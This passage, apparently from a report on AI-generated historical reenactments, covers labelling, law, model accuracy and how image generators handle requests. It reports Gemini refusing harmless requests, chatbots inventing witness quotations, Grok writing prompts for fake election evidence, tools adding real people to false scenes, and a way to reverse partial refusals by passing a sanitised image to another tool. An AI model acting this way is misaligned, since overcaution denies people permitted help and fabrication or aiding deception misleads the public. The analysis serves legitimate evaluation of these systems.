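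### A rough estimate of what labels achieve

These results can be used to estimate how much labels protect viewers of a clip like the one of Carter. The estimate is the share of copies that still have a label, multiplied by the share of viewers who notice it and by the effect of a warning on those viewers.

In Indicator's first audit, 33% of copies had a label. Nobody seems to have measured how many people notice such labels in an ordinary social media feed, so the figure of 50% for that share is an assumption. In the experiment on Carter, a specific warning reduced the share of people who relied on the deepfake from 86.5% to 47.1%, a drop of 39.4 percentage points.

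0.33 × 0.50 × 39.4 = 6.5 percentage points

On these figures, labels would reduce the share of viewers who believe the clip from 86.5% to 80%. With the smaller effect from the influencer's video, the drop would be about 5 percentage points. If every platform matched the 67% labeling rate of LinkedIn and Pinterest, and nine in ten viewers noticed the label, the share would fall to about 63%. If every copy had a label and every viewer noticed it, 47% would still believe the clip.

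The estimate is probably generous. Indicator checked its own uploads, and later copies and screen recordings are likely to have fewer labels. A banner under a post is also weaker than a warning shown on its own before the video. A notice inside the picture could work better than these figures indicate, because it survives more copying and is harder to overlook.

### What the law requires

New laws should increase the share of copies that carry a mark. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission. Companies that provide generative models must mark the output so that software can detect it. Organisations that use the models must disclose any deepfakes they publish.

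The European Commission says the definition of a deepfake covers content that resembles real people, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". A clip of Elizabeth II quarrelling with Thatcher would probably qualify if it looked like a leaked recording. It is less clear whether a clip of Vesuvius erupting in AD 79 would qualify, because nobody would take it for authentic film, but some viewers might take a wrong detail in it as truthful. The duty to disclose doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who posts the quarrel for fun need not label it.

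The code of practice explains how companies can comply. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories agree to put a label or icon where people will notice it, normally inside the content itself, according to Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The law firm Philip Lee adds that people must be able to see it by the time they first encounter the content.

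The act has a lighter rule for deepfakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The makers of these works must still disclose the deepfakes, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A series like *On This Day... 1776* could presumably use its titles or credits. The rule is much less useful for a ten-second clip that looks like security footage, because the clip is not evidently fiction, whatever its maker intended.

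The California AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU rules. It covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Providers must embed hidden information about a file's origin and give users the option of a visible label. They must also supply a free tool for detecting content their systems generate, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. State authorities can seek penalties, but private individuals can't sue under the act.

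From January 2027, the California law will also bar large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data if they can feasibly keep it, which addresses the problem *The Washington Post* found. From January 2028, new cameras and phones must be able to mark genuine recordings, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). Someone who films police violence on such a phone would have better evidence if an officer claimed the video was AI-generated.

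Companies have been slow to comply with the requirement to offer detection tools. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for these tools from 13 companies. Seven appeared to have no public tool, and only one of the available tools recognised all the images from its own company, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*.

China has required labels since 1 September 2025. Services must put a visible notice on generated images and videos that could confuse the public, and embed hidden information in the file. Platforms must check for that information and tell viewers when they find it. If they find none, they describe the content as possibly generated when the uploader declares it as such, and as suspected of being generated when they only detect signs of AI. Users can ask for a copy without the visible notice, but the service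 must make them accept responsibility for labelling it and must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

The Chinese system gives viewers more information about uncertainty than a single label does. It also leaves a record of people who ask for unlabelled content, which could deter satire of officials as well as fraud.

### Do labels mostly burden honest users?

Labels seem to burden the people who cause the least trouble, such as a history teacher who follows the rules and uses a commercial service that marks its output. Someone who sets out to deceive can choose a tool that adds no marks, as Indicator points out, or run a model on their own computer.

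Labels and provenance data can also harm people who use AI honestly. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which people thought even true headlines were less accurate when a label attributed them to AI, because they assumed that AI had made up the whole story. A careful reconstruction of the Tulsa massacre could lose credibility in the same way, while an unlabeled fake would not. Provenance data could also expose someone who makes pictures of government abuses, though the EU code encourages companies to leave private information out of it.

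The objection is right about determined liars, but many people mislead others by accident. A mark would have helped the ITV director who mistook a video game for IRA film, or a viewer who found the Long March clip without its caption. Marks also help the teacher if a stranger later presents the clip as real, because a surviving watermark can show where it came from. These benefits justify invisible marks. Visible labels need more care because the wrong words can make true history look false.

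### What a label on a reenactment should tell viewers

The label "AI-generated" shows how a clip was made, but not whether the event happened. Viewers could conclude from it that AI invented the massacre in the Tulsa clip, or that AI merely illustrated a real quarrel in the clip of Elizabeth II and Thatcher.

A better label would separate what the evidence supports from what the maker invented. The teacher's clip could be labeled "AI reconstruction. Ash cloud based on Pliny's eyewitness account. People invented." The quarrel at the palace needs only "Invented scene. No record of this argument." If the mayor's clip is labeled as the builder's account, the label could add "No recording exists."

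Nobody seems to have tested labels like these on generated reenactments, but there are reasons to expect them to work better. They name the specific inventions, like the warnings that helped Butler's students and unlike the proposed disclaimer for *The Crown*. They also give viewers something to put in place of the invented account, which should help if Spearing and colleagues' explanation is right.

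A long label would fill the screen, and people would stop reading it. The picture could carry one line about whatever is most likely to mislead viewers, and the C2PA metadata could hold a full list of sources and inventions for teachers and journalists. Viewers would still see the line if a platform removed the metadata. In a video, the line could change with the scene, stating that a politician's words come from a transcript while she gives a speech, and that the conversation is invented once she walks offstage.

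A model often can't verify the details in a user's request, but it could label them "from the user's script, not checked". It should call a detail "documented" only when it can name the document, because using that word for unchecked details would repeat the mistake in the opening line of *Baby Reindeer*.

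## How accurate can a generated reenactment be, and how accurate should it be?

A label saying that a street in a generated clip follows the evidence helps viewers only if the street does follow it. Image models make characteristic mistakes about the past because of how they learn, and newer systems correct some of these mistakes by searching the web before generating an image. But no system can look up a detail that nobody recorded, and a realistic scene needs many such details.

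### Why generated history looks like a film

During training, an image model processes billions of pictures with nearby text and learns which visual patterns tend to go with which words. To make a picture, many models start with random noise and remove it in small steps, keeping patterns that fit the prompt. Neither training nor generation involves checking a date or a source.

Meyer explains in *“Platform Realism”* that a model asked for the look of the 1940s may draw on photographs from that decade, but also on staged magazine pictures, Hollywood films from the 1980s and video games. Meyer borrows the critic Fredric Jameson's word "pastness" for the result, a general impression of age that belongs to no particular day or place. In *False Heroes and a Disappearing Soldier*, Nickl finds nineteenth-century history painting, blockbuster films and computer games combined in one generated picture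 of Elon Musk as a Roman gladiator. Pictures of film gladiators are far more common online than pictures of excavated armour, so a model has more chances to learn from the films.

Developers then tune models to produce pictures that people like. Meyer describes a filter that selected training images for "high visual quality", based on ratings mostly from a small group of American and European men. Companies also record which results their customers enlarge and share. If viewers prefer scenes that look the way they expect, this tuning will favour those scenes even over more accurate ones.

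OpenAI's Gold Rush clip from 2024 fits this explanation. Antell and colleagues describe a flowing stream, a blue sky and men on horseback, as in a western. KQED noticed that women, children and non-white people were missing, and westerns often left them out too. OpenAI had not disclosed Sora's training data when anlen and Cizek tested the model, so outsiders can't trace the clip to particular films. The clip's title calls it historical footage, but no footage of the Gold Rush can exist, because film cameras came about forty years later. Photographs do survive, and some show women and Chinese miners.

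In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) measured habits like these in three freely available image models. They combined 100 everyday activities with ten periods, in prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century", and generated 30,000 images. Other AI models then checked the images for objects that did not belong to the period. For Stable Diffusion 3, the worst of the three, they flagged a fifth of the nineteenth-century images and a quarter of the 1930s images. One eighteenth-century scene included headphones, probably because pictures of people listening to music often include them.

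These error rates are rough, since the automatic checks agreed with human judges only 75% of the time, and newer image models probably do better. But models may also be poor at catching such errors afterwards. *AnachroBench* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, using pairs of images in which one contained an anachronism. The models recognized the objects about equally well in both images, but were much worse at relating them to the historical setting in the one with the anachronism. A model asked to check its own picture may therefore see the headphones without noticing that they are out of place.

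### Gemini's German soldiers

Image models learn mostly from Western, commercial pictures, according to DIZH's *Synthetic archives* (2025), so developers sometimes add instructions to users' prompts to make the people in the results more varied. Meyer reports that OpenAI began doing this in 2022. For example, if a user asked for a picture of a family, ChatGPT might add a picnic and a mention of diversity before passing the request to the image model.

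Google's Gemini chatbot, which began making pictures of people in February 2024, apparently did something similar. When a user asked for an illustration of a German soldier from 1943, it produced four. *The Anachronism Machine* (Baron, 2025) describes them as a white man, an East Asian woman, a Black man and a woman whose ethnicity is hard to guess, all in uniforms like those of the Nazi period. Other users got Asian Vikings and female popes. Three weeks after the launch, following an outcry on social media, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

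In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a Google executive gave two causes for the failures in Gemini's image generation. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range would be wrong. Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Baron writes that the pictures of soldiers imagined a reality that was "simply not possible in 1943". This is slightly too strong as a general rule about German uniforms, because a few thousand Indian volunteers, mostly former prisoners of war, did serve in them. A model should depict these men when a user asks for them. Gemini varied the soldiers and Sora left people out of the Gold Rush town, both without evidence. Consulting the records would have led to a more varied town and less varied soldiers.

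Google brought the feature back in August 2024 with a newer image model, at first for paying customers. A larger change came later, when some systems became able to look things up. By March 2026, Google's Nano Banana Pro could search the web for text before generating an image, but not for reference pictures, according to *Gen-Searcher* (2026).

### What chatbots got wrong about atrocities in Ukraine

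When a language model plans a picture, its mistakes about history can end up in the scene. *High-Risk Memories?* measured such mistakes in text answers, not pictures. In September 2023, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard 74 questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. The questions covered the Holocaust and violence against Poles and Ukrainians, including death tolls and who was responsible. Two people compared the 666 answers with a baseline drawn from Western and Ukrainian experts, and noted any moral commentary.

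The most accurate combinations of chatbot and language, such as Bard in English, fully matched the baseline only about half the time. Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian did so about 30% of the time or less. The chatbots were generally more accurate on broad questions about the Holocaust than on lesser-known massacres. On the broad questions, Bard and ChatGPT in English were right about 70% of the time. None of ChatGPT's answers in Ukrainian about atrocities against Ukrainians was fully correct. More than half of Bard's answers contained invented material. The inventions the researchers found included quotations from witnesses who never existed.

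The moral commentary was just as uneven. ChatGPT added it to more than half of its answers in English and Russian, but Bing Chat added it to only 20% to 25%. Bard condemned or drew lessons from particular atrocities against Poles in over 80% of its English answers, but only about a quarter as often in Russian. People who asked about the same massacre in different languages could therefore get different impressions of how much it mattered.

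These percentages are weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. The researchers also recorded only one answer to each question, although a chatbot's answers vary. The weakness on obscure events will probably last longer, because models have less material to learn from. A film made from such answers could give an invented witness a face and a voice.

### What searching can add

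ChatGPT's image tool gained a "thinking mode" in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), this mode can reason about a request and use live search results before it produces a picture. *ToolArtist* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that goes further. It identifies missing information, searches for text and reference pictures, and draws. It can then inspect the result, search again and draw a corrected version.

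Zhao and colleagues found that ToolArtist outperformed both open-source models of the same kind and systems that use the model for only part of the process. Their tests included 732 prompts about 244 countries and regions. These prompts came with checklists of relevant knowledge, so mistakes about anything not listed could have gone unnoticed.

Finding the right reference picture is hard in itself. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that search for reference pictures and then draw from them, using 500 requests for things that had just appeared in the news, such as new products and clothes. The best system built on a general-purpose model found a correct reference for 51.5% of the requests. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task reached 67.2%. This model first read about the item, then compared candidate pictures with several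 sources and cropped out anything else in the frame.

Li and colleagues kept only requests for which at least half of the search results showed the wrong thing, so ordinary requests should go better. But historical requests can have the same problem. A search for a Gold Rush town may well return pictures of the set of a western, and a system that copies them will repeat the film's mistakes with more confidence.

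Searching can establish what kind of hat miners wore if someone photographed or described one. If nobody recorded the expression on a particular miner's face, the image model will invent it, because it still has to draw a face.

### Sorting a scene into documented, inferred and invented

Suppose a user asks for a scene of Abraham Lincoln quarrelling in 1862 with George McClellan, the general who commanded the Union's largest army. Suppose also that the only evidence of the meeting is a line in a clerk's diary saying that McClellan called on the president one afternoon and stayed for an hour. The diary is imaginary, but many real meetings left no better record.

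The system could classify each element viewers will see as documented if a source records it directly, inferred if related evidence makes it likely, or invented if nothing supports it.

| What viewers see | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| McClellan visiting Lincoln | The diary | Documented |
| The two men's features | Photographs from that year | Documented |
| The furniture | A drawing of Lincoln's office from 1864 | Inferred |
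| McClellan's uniform | Photographs of him on other days | Inferred |
| Where each man sits or stands | None | Invented |
| Their expressions and gestures | None | Invented |
| The quarrel | None | Invented |

There is some evidence for the men's features, the uniform and the furniture, which fill most of the frame, but none for the quarrel, which is the reason the user wanted the scene. A single score such as "70% documented" would therefore be badly misleading. The sorting also has to separate aspects of the same subject, because photographs show the shape of Lincoln's nose but are not evidence that he scowled in this scene.

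"Inferred" covers a wide range of probabilities. McClellan almost certainly wore his uniform to see the president, but somebody could easily have moved the furniture between 1862 and 1864. Archaeologists and architectural historians face the same problem when they make computer models of lost buildings. Under Principle 4 of the London Charter, a set of standards for such work, makers should tell users whether they are seeing the existing state, an evidence-based restoration or a hypothesis, and how uncertain it is. The results should also distinguish between levels of probability. For the meeting, the system could mark the uniform "almost certain" and the furniture "likely".

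The model could give the user two versions of the picture, a normal one and one that shows the documented parts in colour, the inferred parts in grey and the invented parts as outlines. By switching between them, the user would see that the raised arm and the pointing finger have no source. The normal version could carry the caption "The visit is recorded, but the quarrel is invented."

The system that does the sorting can make mistakes. For example, it might find the 1864 drawing but miss a letter describing how Lincoln's staff rearranged the room. Such an omission hardly matters in a classroom exercise, but a documentary maker would need to check the sources, as the Archival Producers Alliance expects for any re-creation.

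### When accuracy makes a scene easier to mistake for a record

The history teacher has good reason to want an accurate eruption, since Butler's students learned both the facts and the errors in films. *From Remembering to Shaping* (Yang, Nah and colleagues, 2026) also cites research suggesting that pictures can convey complex ideas about heritage better than text alone.

Correct details make the invented parts of a reenactment more believable, as accurate costumes do in a docudrama. OpenAI warned that, without safeguards, the greater realism of its 2026 image model could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events.

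Baron gives the example of a picture of Lincoln holding a portable stereo. Anyone who knows when the stereo was invented will see the joke, but nothing in the picture would show a child that it is wrong. Gemini's images of soldiers caused a scandal within weeks because the mistake was so obvious. If a system gets the faces, uniforms and street right but puts the wrong badge on one sleeve, hardly anybody will notice. Better systems will make fewer errors, but viewers may then stop looking for the ones that remain.

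A careful drawing of Pompeii can have the right roofs without being photorealistic, so the conflict is smaller than it seems. Butler's experiments did not compare drawn scenes with photographic ones, so they are not evidence that pupils need the eruption to look like camera footage.

How accurate a scene should be depends on its purpose. A clip about Roman building needs accurate roofs. In a clip about the ash cloud, the roofs can be approximate if the teacher says so, but the ash should fall the way the evidence suggests. Neither clip needs a shaky camera or film grain, which would make it look like real footage.

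### Style, several versions and notes

A visibly non-photographic style stays with an image when people repost it, but it doesn't always prevent the image from passing for a record. Before photography, people recorded events in paintings and engravings, so a viewer might mistake a generated engraving for a print from the time. When De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić asked Stable Diffusion XL for seventeenth-century scenes without specifying a style, 93% of the results looked like engravings.

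A safer choice is a style that the period could not have produced. DIZH's *AI-generated history videos* describes popular clips that follow a gladiator's day as if he had filmed it on a smartphone. Few people will mistake these clips for records of ancient Rome, though they may still believe the armour is accurate. For a meeting in 1985, a drawing would be safer than realistic video.

Models don't always follow style instructions. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion XL for photorealism, 83% of its seventeenth-century scenes still looked like engravings. Newer models probably follow instructions better. A more lasting objection to drawings is that they can make a massacre seem less serious, and some survivors may find a cartoon of one insulting.

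Generating several versions of a scene has become easy. ChatGPT's thinking mode can make up to eight pictures with consistent characters at once, according to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*. A user could see Lincoln and McClellan quarrelling, talking calmly and sitting in silence, much as Errol Morris filmed conflicting accounts of a shooting. But someone could still post only the quarrel, and the versions would share the model's mistakes, so a wrong map on the wall in all of them might look like a confirmed fact.

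Showing several versions of an event can also suggest that they all have equal support. Versions should differ only where the sources conflict or lack information, so a system should not show a well-documented massacre next to a version in which nobody died. Gemini offered four versions of its German soldier, but the differences between them did not reflect anything historians were unsure about.

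Notes can describe uncertainty much more precisely than a visual style can, but viewers may skip them or never receive them. *Guided Decision Making for User Engagement* points out that users of virtual reconstructions are often professionals who know how to assess sources critically. A detailed scale of probabilities may suit them but confuse other viewers.

A note can also be too vague to help. In the Ukraine audit, ChatGPT often told users to avoid oversimplifying a complex period, which is good advice but doesn't tell them which figure is in doubt. Notes are even harder to write for Google's Genie 3, which generates places that people can explore. Starling Lab (2026) points out that each user gets a different environment, so nobody can check it and write the notes in advance.

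The style probably matters most for a clip that will circulate online. Several versions work best in a classroom, where the teacher can make sure pupils see all of them. Notes are most useful to people who want to check or reuse the scene. When the evidence is as thin as the clerk's diary, the system could also show less, such as McClellan going into the White House and coming out an hour later, without showing the conversation.

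## What do current systems do when asked?

Leading commercial systems will probably produce an image of Lincoln quarrelling with McClellan if a user asks for one. The companies' published rules deal mainly with living people, elections and deception, and contain very little about history. Outside testers have concentrated on the same subjects, so there is good evidence that these systems will fake a scene of ballot fraud, but almost none about how they respond to requests from history teachers.

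### What the companies say they allow

| Company | Depicting real people | Misleading scenes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT can depict public figures unless they opt out | Bans election interference and hiding that AI made something |
| Google | No stated block on living public figures | Bans misleading claims made in order to deceive |
| xAI | Bans pornographic depictions of real people | No clear election policy |
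| Meta | Election plan gives no safeguards for its image tools | Terms for its Llama models ban disinformation |
| Midjourney | Bans inflammatory pictures of public figures | Bans pictures made for political campaigns |
| Anthropic | Offers no image, video or audio models | Bans misinformation |

Much of what the companies publish is about elections, because the United States held midterms in November 2026. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared their plans in June 2026. Google's plan covered deceptive advertising and YouTube videos but did not explain how it would stop people from making deceptive pictures with Google's own models. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, can't make a photorealistic video, but it can write a prompt for a model that can.

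OpenAI has the most detailed rules. On 20 October it added one to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). If someone asks for an image that depicts election interference or might discourage voting, ChatGPT now draws it as a cartoon. OpenAI wants to make people less likely to mistake an imagined scene for documentary evidence, while still allowing illustration and social commentary.

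This is close to the advice to use a visibly non-photographic style, and it avoids a refusal. But the rule doesn't mention past elections. A teacher might want a realistic picture of officials in 1960s Mississippi turning away Black citizens trying to register to vote. That is election interference, so the system may produce a cartoon instead.

OpenAI also has a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under its principle "Seeking the Truth Together", ChatGPT should be objective by default while leaving the user in control. OpenAI explains the principle in terms of political conversations, but it is harder to apply to pictures, because someone who asks for a picture of Lincoln's quarrel hasn't asked whether the quarrel took place.

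Google's general policy on generative AI allows exceptions for educational, documentary and artistic purposes, which is probably the most helpful provision for reenactments in any of these policies. The policy also bans misleading claims made with intent to deceive, but a model can rarely detect that intent in a one-line prompt.

### How OpenAI stopped blocking public figures

In January 2024, OpenAI promised that DALL-E, its image model at the time, would decline requests for pictures of real people, including election candidates (Kayser-Bril, *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*). Before that year's European elections, the research group AlgorithmWatch found that two of the largest image generator providers were not following safeguards they had recently announced.

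The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) also found gaps that March, when it tried 40 prompts about the US presidential election on four generators, two of which used DALL-E. It got election disinformation in 41% of cases. But OpenAI's block did stop more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the main parties' candidates in the month before the election (Greene, 2025).

DALL-E was also much stricter than its rivals. In August 2024 NewsGuard asked three generators to illustrate the same 20 false claims. DALL-E illustrated 2 of them, Midjourney 9 and xAI's Grok 16.

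On 25 March 2025, OpenAI released a new image generator inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described it as much more capable than DALL-E and able to produce photorealistic pictures. OpenAI also stopped blocking images of adult public figures. Anyone who objected had to fill in a form to opt out, according to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, wrote that people who work at AI labs should not decide what everyone else may create.

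Six months later OpenAI chose the opposite rule for living people in Sora, requiring them to opt in. It told CJR that "hyperrealistic video and audio" raised particular concerns about likeness and deception. Treating video differently from still images was reasonable when stills were less convincing. But by April 2026 OpenAI was also warning about the "heightened realism" of its image generator, and it kept the opt-out rule there.

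### What OpenAI's own figures measure

OpenAI checks the request, any photographs the user uploads, and the finished image. It checks the uploads because a harmless photograph and a harmless instruction can combine into a harmful edit. Its safety documents for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and Images 2.5 (September 2026) report how well these checks worked against prompts written to defeat them.

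For Images 2.0, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from such prompts. An automated grader classified 685 of them (22%) as violating OpenAI's policies. An image monitor caught 598 of those, and a check on the prompt's wording caught another 60. Users would have seen the remaining 27.

OpenAI summarised this as 99.1% safe output. That figure is correct, but it includes 2,427 images that broke no rule and so did not need to be caught. The checks caught 96.1% of the images that did break a rule.

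The "thinking mode" of Images 2.0 reached a similar total in a different way, with 99.2% of 6,944 attempts ending safely. OpenAI trained it to give safe completions, so it produced banned images in only 464 attempts (6.7%). The checks then missed 58 of those images, or one in eight.

OpenAI divided the results for the two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, by policy area. The table gives the share of test prompts for which the user would have seen a banned image.

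| Policy area | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 (Sunburst) | Images 2.5 (Flare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

OpenAI says that none of the differences in the table is statistically significant. In the political category, the rate of banned images fell by about two thirds from Images 2.0 to Sunburst, but the percentages are consistent with a set of 282 prompts, which would mean a drop from three banned images to one.

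The figures also depend heavily on the test. In April, 27 of 3,112 images from Images 2.0 (about 0.9%) got through. In September, OpenAI reported a 1.64% failure rate for the same product, presumably because the prompts or grading had changed.

Neither of the last two rows covers only reenactments of real people. OpenAI doesn't define "Political" in the document. "Other" includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, but also religious figures, religious satire and attempts to trick the model. A fake picture of a mayor taking an envelope of cash could belong in either row. Because "Other" includes religious satire, blocking some jokes that the law protects in many countries also counts as a success.

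A low score here doesn't show how a system handles legitimate requests about history, because every prompt in the test was an attempt to get a banned image. A system that refused all requests would score a perfect 0%. Two systems could get the same score even if one refused 1% of history teachers' requests and the other refused 40%.

OpenAI could probably report some of the missing information, such as how many of the 2,427 harmless images its checks would have blocked. That number would still be a poor guide to classroom use, because the prompts behind those images were meant to cause trouble.

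### What outside testers got

In autumn 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Grok depicted all fifteen and Meta AI depicted everyone except Taylor Swift. ChatGPT depicted about half, including JD Vance and Kamala Harris. Sora showed only people who had shared their likeness through its cameo feature. Google's Gemini was one of the strictest until an update that October, after which it made realistic pictures of Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Swift.

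The Tow Center's test shows which people a system will depict, but it doesn't show whether the system will help deceive anyone. Standing at a protest is legal and ordinary for a politician, so a system that made the picture did not necessarily make a mistake. Grok and Meta AI both tried to depict Zohran Mamdani, then running for mayor of New York, but did not get his face right.

NewsGuard tested Google's Nano Banana Pro with 30 plainly false claims from its database, all of which had spread online in October and November 2025 (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025, *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*). The claims covered health, American and European politics, the Middle East, big brands and Russian influence operations. The testers turned each claim into a short prompt, and the model illustrated all 30 at the first attempt.

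Nine of the prompts involved public figures, and the model depicted them every time. In one picture the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announces from a government podium that giving Tylenol during circumcisions has been linked to autism.

Thirty out of thirty is a striking result, but some of the pictures were charts or screenshots, which raise different problems from a reenactment. NewsGuard also included no true claims for comparison, so the test can't show whether the model ignored the falsehood or couldn't detect it. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells data on false claims to AI companies, but anyone could repeat the test.

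The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, ran a broader study between February and August 2026, described in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Researchers gave six chatbots false claims about voting machines, non-citizen voters and similar subjects, then asked image, video and audio tools for fake evidence, which every tool produced. The results included depictions of a person pushing a stack of ballots into a drop box, a government memo about millions of ineligible voters and a police-style raid on a voter registration drive.

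In October, the researchers repeated the image tests. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements at only one company. The company was evidently OpenAI, since ChatGPT had sometimes produced realistic fakes in the first round but consistently answered with cartoons in the second.

EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that two of six image generators had made convincing fakes easier to create, while the others had changed little. Gemini's images had become more realistic and no longer had a visible watermark, though they kept the hidden one. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting, with some garbled text, after refusing to make it in April.

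A week after OpenAI announced the cartoon rule, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. This finding and the Brennan Center's result can both be true, because the cartoon rule applies to scenes of election interference, and a false picture that embarrasses a candidate may contain no ballots or polling stations.

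The 80% figure is harder to reconcile with the 0.35% that OpenAI reported for political images. The two figures probably measure different things. OpenAI counted images that its grader flagged as breaking its policies, while NewsGuard counted images that supported a false claim. If OpenAI's policies permit most pictures of politicians doing things they never did, a system can follow those policies almost perfectly and still illustrate most of NewsGuard's claims. A reader who saw only OpenAI's figure could easily think that such pictures were rare.

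DALL-E illustrated only 10% of the claims NewsGuard tested it on in 2024. The two tests used different claims, so they don't show exactly how much changed, but the results fit what one would expect from OpenAI's policies.

### Chatbots reject claims that image models illustrate

The six chatbots in the Brennan Center's study disputed every conspiracy theory, even though the researchers posed as sympathisers and kept pressing. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, had expected the chatbots to give in. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that they disagreed politely, often praising the user's patriotism before giving the facts.

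Half of the chatbots' answers still contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that someone could rig an election by bribing one election worker, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

The image tools illustrated the same kinds of claims, and some of these tools came from the companies whose chatbots had rejected those claims. For example, ChatGPT would say that mass ballot fraud was a myth but, at least in the spring, might also make a realistic picture of it.

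One reason is probably the form of the request. Developers train chatbots to answer questions like "Did this happen?" correctly, but a request for a picture has no correct answer in that sense, because people often ask for pictures of things that never happened. Most of them are writing stories or making jokes, and an image model that drew only real events couldn't help them.

The purpose of a request also seems to matter. The researchers asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, because the request made the deception obvious. Grok wrote the prompts, and at one point responded that "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." Given these prompts, every image tool produced at least some of the scenes. A single prompt for a person at a drop box doesn't show that it is one of a hundred or why somebody wants the image.

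A chatbot's description of its own rules is therefore poor evidence of how the system behaves. Just after Nano Banana Pro had illustrated all 30 claims, NewsGuard asked Gemini about the model's safeguards. Gemini replied that it had some to stop it from knowingly generating false information about matters of public interest.

For historical scenes, a company could have its chatbot write the picture's caption. If the chatbot finds no record of a quarrel between Lincoln and McClellan, for example, it could note that in the caption.

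### Details that nobody requested

For three of NewsGuard's 30 claims, Nano Banana Pro added details that made the falsehood more convincing. The testers asked for an MSNBC broadcast reporting that Israel had threatened to assassinate two American commentators. They did not name a presenter, but the model put a real one, Nicolle Wallace, on the screen. Another prompt concerned an insulting post by the head of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, and the model supplied her name, Julie Masino, in an invented social media handle.

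Chomnalez and Rubinson think the model searched for extra information to make the second picture more realistic. If so, the ability that helps a system find the right hat for a Gold Rush miner also led it to attribute a false statement to a real woman. The company told NewsGuard that she had never said it.

Norden told Hendrix that the Brennan Center's researchers also found that the tools often added unrequested government seals and real officials to pictures. People look for these details when deciding whether a document is genuine.

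Adding a real person's name or face that the user didn't request is worse than adding headphones to an eighteenth-century room, because it can implicate someone the user never meant to accuse. Prompt-based checks are poorly suited to preventing this, because the name or face first appears in the output.

The same problem could arise with historical scenes. If a user asks for "a general arguing with Lincoln", a model with search might choose McClellan and give him the correct uniform, leaving the user with a much more specific claim than they intended. It would be safer to keep unnamed people unrecognisable or ask whom the user means.

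### Partial refusals

Systems often remove part of a requested scene instead of refusing to make it. When Brennan Center researchers asked a tool from the video company Runway to show someone tampering with postal ballots, it made the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The researchers then gave the picture to another company's tool, which put the ballots back.

Ahmed suggests that refusing outright may sometimes be better than making an edit that anyone can reverse. This seems right for a scene whose only likely use is fraud. The risk of reversal is smaller if the safe version looks different throughout, as a cartoon does, because changing one object won't turn it back into a photograph.

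Safeguards can also vary within a single product. In the spring, a slower version of ChatGPT refused to make a realistic Homeland Security memo without a label marking it as fictional, but a faster version removed the label on request. OpenAI has since fixed this. In October, the faster version drew the memo as a cartoon, and the slower one refused to make it at all. The remaining difference matters little for fraud, but people can still get different answers to the same request depending on which version they use.

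Silently changing a request can also mislead honest users. Suppose a teacher asks for a scene from a documented case of ballot fraud and gets a picture of somebody posting letters. If the system doesn't mention the change, the teacher may assume the fraud looked like that. The picture would still count as a success in OpenAI's figures, since it breaks no policy.

### What the tests leave out

These tests measure what systems produce, not what happens to the results. EconoTimes points out that the election studies don't measure how many voters saw such pictures or whether anyone voted differently. The tests also reveal little about consistency. NewsGuard tried each prompt only once, but the same prompt can succeed one day and fail the next.

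More importantly, none of the outside tests measured wrongful refusals by requesting a well-documented event and counting how often a system declined, altered the scene or turned it into a cartoon. Such refusals do happen. Google admitted in 2024 that Gemini had been rejecting harmless requests for pictures, and OpenAI's block on depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. applied to teachers as well as everyone else.

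In their tests for political bias, OpenAI and Anthropic both mark a chatbot down for declining to discuss certain political topics, as Bernard notes. Neither of OpenAI's 2026 safety documents for images contains an equivalent figure for refusals.

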